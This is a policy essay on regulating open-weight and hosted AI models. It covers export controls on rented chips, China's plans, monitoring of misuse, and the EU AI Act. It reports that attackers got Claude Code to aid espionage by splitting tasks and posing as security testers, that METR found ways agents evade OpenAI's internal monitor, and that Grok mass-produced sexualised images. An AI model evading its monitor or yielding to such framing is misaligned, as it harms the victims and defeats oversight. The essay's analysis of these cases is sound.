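A licence requirement for publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The usual precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The government classed strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes and told him he needed a licence.

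Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the panel treated it as speech. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes speakers get official permission in advance, which American courts rarely allow. The panel also objected that licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were largely free from review by judges.

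The case is well known but weak authority, because the full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. The panel had also stressed that its holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order dealt with what the program did, regardless of what its author meant to express.

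Weights fit the second case better than the first. A cryptographer can read Snuffle's source code to learn how it works, but people don't read the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's model to learn its engineers' ideas. They mostly want the weights so they can run the model. However, researchers also study weights directly, and developers make deliberate choices about what a model will say. A court could reasonably decide that publishing weights for research is speech, and still allow limits on a model that helps people build weapons.

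Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because the protections would improve the scheme even if a court later decided that weights are not speech. The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and must go to court to justify any lasting ban. A licensing scheme for weights that followed *Freedman* would have published standards and a short deadline, after which officials would need a judge's agreement to stop the release. The letter that took Fable 5 offline had neither standards nor a deadline.

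### China's plans for tiers

Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, so Beijing's rules on publication may soon affect users more than Washington's do. Until recently Beijing encouraged publication, with good reason. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Publishing a model lets developers around the world improve it and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to it. China's banks, ministries and armed forces can also run the weights offline, so no supplier can cut off their access.

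Many Chinese scholars nevertheless want "tiered governance", in which the rules become stricter as models become more dangerous. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

| Technology | What its developer would have to do before publishing |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Register it with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Pass a security assessment and comply with export controls |
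| Core technology that affects national security | Keep it closed in principle, or open it only within strict limits |

Chen's plan is almost the reverse of the American rule of 2025, under which BIS controlled closed weights but not publication. Chen would control publication, which nobody can undo. It is difficult to decide which models belong in which tier. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could be used to find security holes. Read literally, the second criterion would block the publication of almost every good coding model, certainly including GLM-5.3.

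In July the Chinese commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials at the meetings also suggested treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security offence. Nine days after news of the talks broke, Xi Jinping gave a speech at a conference in Shanghai calling for encouragement of open source and for early warning and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

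In October Beijing announced draft export controls. Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes them as a potential shift in China's long-standing embrace of open-weight models. The draft does not bind developers until the government adopts it, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still available as an open-weight model in early December. Chen's and Huang's proposals help show the choices the government faces, but they are scholars' suggestions, not the text of the draft. The most important choice for foreign users is whether a security review would cover all frontier models or only those with a specific dangerous ability. A review of all frontier models would probably cover every new flagship model from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, while the narrower review could leave most of them free to download.

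*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), written two months before the draft, considered what might make Beijing intervene. Webster thought fear of dissidents was an unlikely reason, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He found a major cyberattack, or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen, more plausible. He added that Chinese models trail American ones by several months, so Beijing can watch what goes wrong in the United States before deciding whether to publish something similar. This gives officials some time only if the dangerous ability appears in an American model first and somebody notices it.

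Beijing could enforce a ban on publishing model weights, because the leading developers are few and within its reach, and they hold the only copies before release. Developers may also close their models without being told to. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, a decision Webster attributes mainly to business reasons. It went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Chinese controls would not affect weights that are already online.

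### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has had more success controlling the machines that train models. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even when the chips go to an office in another country. BIS restated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a Malaysian data centre. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

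The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this practice in November 2026 without declaring that renting a chip is an export. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the physical chips according to what the data centre will do with them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

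A second licence requirement covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The two requirements lead to different results in similar cases:

| Case | Licence under the new rule? |
|---|---|
| An exporter ships chips to a Norwegian data centre that will rent a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese AI laboratory | Yes, before shipment |
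| The Norwegian data centre bought its chips for local customers and later takes on the Chinese laboratory | Yes, and the data centre must get it |
| An exporter ships chips to a Malaysian company whose customers are all Malaysian | Yes, because of the country |
| An exporter ships chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia, for American customers | No, if it meets the reporting requirements |
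| A Chinese online shop rents chips in Norway to recommend products | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

The rule took effect on 19 November, on publication in the Federal Register, as its text specifies. BIS had filed it for public inspection on 16 November. Only data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Some reports misstate the start date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the rule itself takes effect in 90 days.

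The rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who owns or controls them. This is narrower than requiring every cloud company to identify every user. It is also much easier to follow than the order Anthropic received in June, because the test is where a company has its headquarters. A German carmaker that employs a Chinese engineer does not count as a Chinese customer.

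Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also made contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Data centres that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to worry about those claims. The rule already applies, although BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

American data centres appear to fall largely outside the rule, because it covers exports and transfers in foreign countries. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia is using hardware that never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover such remote use directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

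### What counts as significant

The rule sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. It covers chips in one data centre or in "linked" ones, which share resources and work as a single system.

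That is a small number for training a leading model. If 760 H100s ran at 40% of their top speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10.5 years

The threshold is a large number of chips for running an existing model. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.4 TB of memory and an H100 has 80 GB, so 18 chips can hold the weights. A customer just under the threshold could run about 30 copies at once, using 24 chips for each copy to leave space for the working record of each conversation.

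BIS therefore chose a sensible limit for its stated aim of keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented American chips. But a company could stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. The company would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the links between sites are slow. It could more easily divide up other useful work, such as running small experiments, producing training data or answering customers' requests.

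### What a cloud company can learn without reading anything

A company that rents out chips can learn a lot about its customers without looking at their data. Each account has a name and usually a company attached. Payment records show which bank or card was used, and connection logs show roughly where people sign in. The provider also knows how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how heavily, because it has to bill the customer and keep the machines cool.

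From these figures it can estimate how much training a customer might have done:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of top speed × seconds

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of top speed for 60 days perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU threshold. A data centre can calculate this even if the customer encrypts everything, because it can still count the customer's chips. The same is true if it hides customers' data the way Apple's private cloud hides what people ask.

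The pattern of use can also help distinguish training from serving customers. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy day and night for weeks, with bursts of activity when the system saves its progress. Traffic from public use rises during the day and falls at night. The difference has become less clear because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results. The model generates huge numbers of answers in the process, which can look like serving customers.

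Patterns also give the provider little evidence of a customer's purpose. This is a problem for the exemption for recommender systems, since a social media company could rent 5,000 chips to choose videos and use them at night to train a chatbot. The provider might notice a change in how the chips communicate, but to find out why, it would probably have to rely on the customer's description or inspect the software.

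Small workloads escape this kind of monitoring almost entirely. A criminal who rents 24 chips to run Kimi with its safeguards removed looks like any start-up running a chatbot. Checking the account might reveal a stolen credit card or a false name, but the number of chips would not be suspicious, and the provider would have to read the requests to learn that the customer was attacking a bank.

When a company buys its own chips, the sale leaves a record, but after that only the company's staff can see what the chips do, because there is no provider to monitor them. American rules are weaker still when a Chinese laboratory uses chips designed by Huawei. Cheung and Wang report that Liang told investors it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so using them is costly, but no American company has to approve it.

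Resellers are the most serious weakness for a rule aimed at large customers. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 3,000 chips to a Singaporean company, which rents them on to a laboratory in Beijing. The data centre's operator sees a Singaporean account paid from a Singaporean bank. The November rule covers indirect access and requires the operator to check who owns the customer. But the reseller may have Chinese customers without having Chinese owners, and only the reseller has a list of its customers. A contract could require it to disclose that list and allow audits. BIS could also punish a dishonest reseller by cutting off its supply of chips, and it has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats work poorly against a company set up recently for a single deal, because it has little other business to lose.

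### Where export controls can work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". The evidence supports this argument if a chokepoint means a stage where a few identifiable companies handle something others cannot easily copy.

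Advanced chips meet this test well, because few companies can make them, each one is a physical object, and a laboratory needs thousands to train a leading model. Large data centres meet it fairly well, although resellers can hide the real customer. A developer meets it until it publishes the weights, because until then it has the only copies. China's draft could be much stronger at this stage than anything the United States now has. Downloaded weights do not meet the test at all, because mirrors and private copies would survive any order to remove them.

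Chip controls can also affect whether laboratories publish their model weights. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve many customers while they train their next models, which is one reason to publish the weights and let others run them. The November rule could worsen that shortage, so in the short term it may encourage the laboratories to publish more of their models, even as it slows the training of new ones. Whether that is a good trade for the United States depends on whether it fears a Chinese government with stronger AI more than criminals with free copies of slightly weaker models. Amodei worries most about the Chinese government, and supports tighter chip controls for that reason.

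The rule's effect will also depend on how many licences Commerce grants, since officials will consider each application separately. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on direct sales of some chips to China. The conditions include a 25% tariff, a cap on volume and strict checks on customers, according to Introl. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes American policy as caught between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls firmly, and considers a middle path more likely than either. If Commerce uses licences for rented chips as bargaining tools in trade talks, Chinese laboratories could keep much of their access at a higher price.

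## The same misuse on hosted services and on private computers

Chip controls do very little to stop people from misusing models they already have. A host should be able to do more, since it can see misuse and stop it. Cases of sexual imagery and cyberattacks can test this, because people have used both hosted and private models for each. The hosts in these cases could stop much of the misuse once they chose to, but one acted late, and nobody knows how much misuse hosts miss.

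### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's account to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. People had been using it to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025, but the practice increased sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

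Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Two research groups also took samples. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The other published its findings in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The three analyses measured different things:

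| Analysis | Images examined | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing; people who looked 18 or younger | 53% of images; 2% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone; of children | 65%, or about 3 million; 101 images, or about 23,000 |

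The last figure has travelled furthest. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled up:

101 ÷ 20,000 × about 4.6 million images ≈ 23,000

Sampling error alone means the true number for the eleven days could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Even the lowest estimate is appalling, but CCDH counted swimwear as sexualised, so some of these images may not meet a legal definition of child abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which is more than the sample can support.

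On 8 January, the ninth day of the surge, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it said the account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing* quotes a further promise to block such images on X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

These limits did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Nine journalists tested Grok after the changes, and Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that it still sexualised people even when the journalists said those people had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, however, Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of such images.

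X also could not withdraw the images Grok had already made. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts.

### What the regulators did

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. Both restored access within about three weeks. Blocking a website is crude, but it works quickly against a hosted service, and no government could block a model that way when it runs on its citizens' own computers.

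Formal investigations have been much slower. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Nine months later, the investigation was still open. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued provisional findings (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's case, opened on 26 January, is also unresolved.

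On 3 February, Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images made on the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. If a chatbot makes an image in a private conversation without searching the internet, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic, and then it requires the company to check users' ages. xAI's servers handled requests both on X and on the standalone service, so the company could have looked for abuse on either.

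X had not examined the danger closely. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Tens of millions of people were using the chatbot by the end of that year.

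Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems for making such images (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers need adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but hosted services are not easy to police when the host is a small website that ignores the law.

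### Image models at home

Good image models are much smaller than good language models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model from 2022, has roughly a billion parameters, which take up about 2 GB at 16 bits each. It runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so no company sees the requests or the pictures. Users can also add small files that let it reproduce a style or a particular person's face.

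Outsiders mostly learn of abuse when someone shares the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. But it is rarely possible to tell from an image file which computer made it. In January 2026 the charity found criminal images on a dark-web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok. Such counts therefore combine the output of hosted and local models, and they miss anything offenders don't share.

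Grok's case also complicates the idea that hosting is safer. A home user needs suitable hardware and some patience, whereas a Grok user needed only to write a short reply to a photo. Grok then published the result where the victim's friends could see it. Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Grok posted far more sexualised images than that every day, although videos and still images are not directly comparable. A host that does not filter requests can do more damage than thousands of hobbyists, because it removes the effort that would have stopped most people.

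### Taking models off download sites

For local models, the closest equivalent to a host is the site where people download them. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. In July, the news site 404 Media found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

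Much the same happened to Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, a collection of image links used to train the model, linked to more than 1,000 confirmed pictures of child abuse. They recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. The company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users soon uploaded the same weights there again.

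Removing a model from a site, or no longer recommending it, probably still reduces casual use, since people who browse Civitai for something else no longer come across a ready-made model of a classmate or a singer. But the site can't recall existing copies. Developers have a better chance of preventing misuse before release, when they can leave sexual images and pictures of children out of the training data. Researchers have similarly filtered out biology texts to make safeguards harder to undo.

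### A British offence of possessing the tool

Under section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating sexual abuse images of children. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a file on a laptop and a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is guilty too.

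People have a defence if they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The law also protects police work, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom's safety functions. Internet services that store users' files do not commit the offence if they did not know about the tool and promptly remove it once they learn of it. This gives a site such as Hugging Face a strong reason to act on complaints but no strong reason to search for such tools.

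The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. An unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion can produce illegal images, but its developers did not make it for that purpose, so owning it should not be a crime under section 72. A version that someone has fine-tuned on abuse images clearly qualifies. The same test would make it hard to prosecute xAI over Grok, a general-purpose chatbot with poor safeguards. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the Act also creates a similar offence for tools that make fake intimate images, including deepfakes of adults.

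Section 72 covers England and Wales. The offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but its offences start in stages. Datalaw Online's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences* reports that a second group started on 29 June and that many others had not yet started. On 25 August, the official text of section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still labelled "prospective", meaning it was not in force. Unless ministers have brought it into force since, prosecutors cannot use it yet.

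Police can already use other laws. Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images of children is illegal in the UK, and since 6 February 2026 so is creating, or asking for, an intimate image of an adult without consent. These offences apply wherever the model runs. Section 72 adds a charge for having the tool, which can be used even when police can't find or decrypt any pictures. Police still need a reason to search the computer, and using a local model doesn't generate a report that would give them one.

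### Espionage through a hosted model

There is better evidence about cyberattacks that use hosted models, mostly because AI companies publish reports on misuse. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

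Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless and told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic says it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the scale of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and shared information with the authorities. It did not say when the attackers started, so the most useful number, the time from their first request to Anthropic's first suspicion, cannot be calculated.

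The warnings to victims are an advantage of hosting. A host's records may show which networks an attacker has tried to enter, so the host can alert organisations that have noticed nothing. But security researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave other companies no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or malware fingerprints, to search for on their own networks. Outsiders also could not check the details. Anthropic first wrote that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

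Google shared more of this kind of evidence in a February 2026 report on misuse of its Gemini models. One case was HONESTCUE, malware that used Gemini to generate new code while it was running. Google first saw samples in September 2025 but did not establish how long anyone had been using them. The report includes technical indicators of the activity, which can help victims whom Google cannot identify.

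The same report covered Xanthorox, a hacking assistant whose sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted model. Google found that it relied on several commercial AI services, including Gemini, and shut down the accounts it had identified. Xanthorox's customers would have been safer from Google if the model had been self-hosted as advertised. Some criminals evidently thought hosted models were worth the risk of detection, though that may change as downloadable models improve.

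### Attacks with open-weight models

The best-documented attack with an open-weight model also used a hosted service. In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber-response agency described malware sent to government officials, which it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian military intelligence group. The malware got its commands from a version of Alibaba's Qwen accessed through Hugging Face. The service that handled these requests could therefore have cut them off.

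A month later the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a prototype that New York University researchers had uploaded to a public malware-scanning site during testing. ESET had described the software correctly, but nobody had used it in an attack. The program ran a small open-weight OpenAI model without connecting to OpenAI. Analysts could identify the model only because the program called it by name. If an attacker instead has a local model write malicious code in advance, the finished code may contain no trace of the model.

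Victims can supply evidence that software samples do not. After the South Korean bank breaches, investigators could trace the intrusions to a tool that reportedly ran on a DeepSeek model. But that was possible only after the banks had been attacked, and knowing which model was used does not show where it ran.

Some private computers are visible to outsiders by accident. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that ran open-weight models and accepted connections from the public internet. At least 201 used instructions written to remove the models' safety limits. The count shows how many computers were exposed, but provides little information about what people were doing with them. It would also miss criminals who were careful to keep their computers closed to outside connections.

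### Misuse that nobody caught

Hosted models account for many of the detailed cases in these reports, but this does not show that they are the main tool of AI-assisted crime. The same pattern would be expected if hosts can search their records and owners of private computers have no reason to report themselves.

Hosts' own figures are hard to interpret too. The share of misuse that a host catches is:

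detection rate = cases caught ÷ (cases caught + cases missed)

Suppose a company reports that it banned 100 accounts for hacking. It caught 91% of the accounts used for hacking if it missed 10 others, but only 5% if it missed 1,900. The published number is the same in both cases. If the company bans 200 accounts the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have improved its monitoring.

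Companies also choose which cases to publish. They have reason to report foolish or unlucky attackers, which makes them look vigilant, and to leave out an attack that ran unnoticed for six months, which would expose them to lawsuits. Anthropic also benefits from publishing alarming cases because they support its argument that powerful models need rules. These interests don't make its account of the espionage campaign false, but a few selected successes can't establish how well hosting works in general.

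Grok provides a useful check because it posted its pictures in public, so outsiders could measure the misuse themselves. xAI could see what people made in the app, but researchers could not, except through some recovered links. Even on the public platform, access depended on the company. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching such images.

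A company may also fail to see what happens on its own machines. In October 2026, the testing group METR reported several ways AI agents could avoid the system OpenAI used to monitor them internally. A host that has deliberately made requests unreadable to itself, as Apple has for its private cloud, will have few cases of misuse to report, however many occur.

Independent testers could estimate how much misuse hosts miss by opening accounts without the monitoring team's knowledge, imitating known attacks against computers set up for the purpose, and recording how many the host noticed and how long it took. If the host caught 12 of 40 test attacks, its detection rate for attacks of that type would be around 30%, with a wide margin of error. Real attackers may be more careful than testers, so this estimate would probably be too high. Testing detection of child abuse images would be harder,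 because the testers might commit a crime by producing them and would need legal protection.

No similar test exists for private computers, because there is no monitoring team to test. Police and researchers learn only of cases that surface through shared images, seized devices, malware samples and reports from victims. They may find more cases as they learn what to look for, even if the amount of local misuse stays the same.

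## The EU AI Act: duties set by capability and use

The European Union's AI Act mostly sets the same duties wherever a model runs. Any law that does this has a problem with private computers, because they have no monitoring team. The Act works well for software that businesses use, because if the software company can't see or stop a system, the business running it usually can. It works much less well for open-weight models, because their developers lose control of them once they are published and many of their users have no duties under the Act.

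### Two triggers

The first trigger for duties under the Act is how a system is used. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring. Article 6 and Annex III list high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit. These uses bring duties to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight.

The second trigger is capability, and it applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers all have some duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more. Article 51 presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

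operations ≈ 6 × parameters used at each step × tokens of training text

In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters that uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. A mixture-of-experts model like this can therefore be very large and still fall outside the presumption.

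The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A hosted service can count its accounts, but people can often download weights without registering. An open-weight model could have as many business users as a hosted one without meeting this test.

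Neither trigger depends on where the servers are. Under Article 2(1), quoted by ETO AGORA, the Act also covers companies based elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. It therefore covers a system that runs on a server in Texas and ranks applicants for a job in Lyon. Recital 97 counts an API, a download and a physical copy as ways of placing a model on the market, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that free models count too. So the EU doesn't have to decide whether letting people use a model amounts to sending it to them, a question that complicated the Fable 5 order.

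*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. It left the computing threshold, the logging duties and the recall power unchanged, but postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so most of the rules for hiring software do not apply yet.

### What open-source developers don't have to do

Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the Act (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption does not cover systems placed on the market or put into service for a high-risk use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. It also does not cover systems that fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50.

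A separate exemption covers open-source general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or an information pack for companies that build on the models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. This division is sensible because outsiders can test published weights but can't read the training data from them.

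To count as open source under the Act, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish information about its architecture and use as well as its weights. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict large users, so a Chinese model whose biggest customers must negotiate separate terms may not qualify.

Open models lose the exemption if they are capable enough to pose systemic risk. Their developers must then test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out. The American testing framework, by contrast, reportedly exempted open models regardless of capability.

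People who alter a model take on its developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴, or about 2.3 million hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone can make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

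### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a Dutch software company sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants. In the hosted version, the chain uploads CVs to the software company's servers. In the local version, the chain runs the program on its own offline machines, using an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

The legal roles are the same in both versions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, in the definition Taylor Wessing quotes, uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The software company is therefore the provider and the chain is the deployer. Alibaba is the provider of the model but not of the hiring tool. If the chain's own programmers downloaded Qwen and built the tool, the chain would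 be both provider and deployer.

Article 43(2) lets the provider assess its own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the tool before it goes on sale. Evidence from actual use therefore matters a great deal. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Deployers have the same duty, with the same limit, under the European Commission's *Article 26*.

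| | Hosted version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and deployer | Software company; supermarket chain | The same |
| Who keeps the logs | The software company, and the chain for any logs it controls | The chain |
| How the provider finds faults | From its own records and customers' reports | From customers' reports |
| What an authority can inspect | The provider's documents and logs; the chain's use of the tool | The provider's documents; the logs on the chain's machines |
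| How an authority can stop the tool | Order the provider to switch it off | Order the provider to recall it, and each customer to stop using it |

Suppose the tool gives low scores to people with career breaks, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. If 40 chains use the hosted version and each has 50 such applicants, the provider can compare 2,000 cases. A chain running the local version sees only its own 50 and could easily miss the pattern. The provider has to monitor the tool after sale in both versions. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience of the tool's use. For the local version, the provider would need a contract under which customers send it statistics, preferably without the CVs.

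A chain that has reason to think the tool poses a risk must suspend it and tell both the provider and the authority. Under Article 79, the authority can also order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days. One change to the hosted version would reach all 40 chains, while the local version would need 40 installations. That is slower but manageable, because the provider knows its customers and each has an address in the EU. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that governments can enforce rules against local deployers much more easily than against foreign developers.

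The amended Article 75 decides which authority supervises a system. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It would supervise a hiring tool that OpenAI built on its own model, and could inspect OpenAI's premises in the EU and order access to the system. A Dutch authority would supervise the company that built on Qwen, and national authorities would supervise the supermarkets in either case. Supervising tools built on someone else's open weights will thus fall mostly to national governments, which were slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight countries had told the Commission who their contact point was by March 2026.

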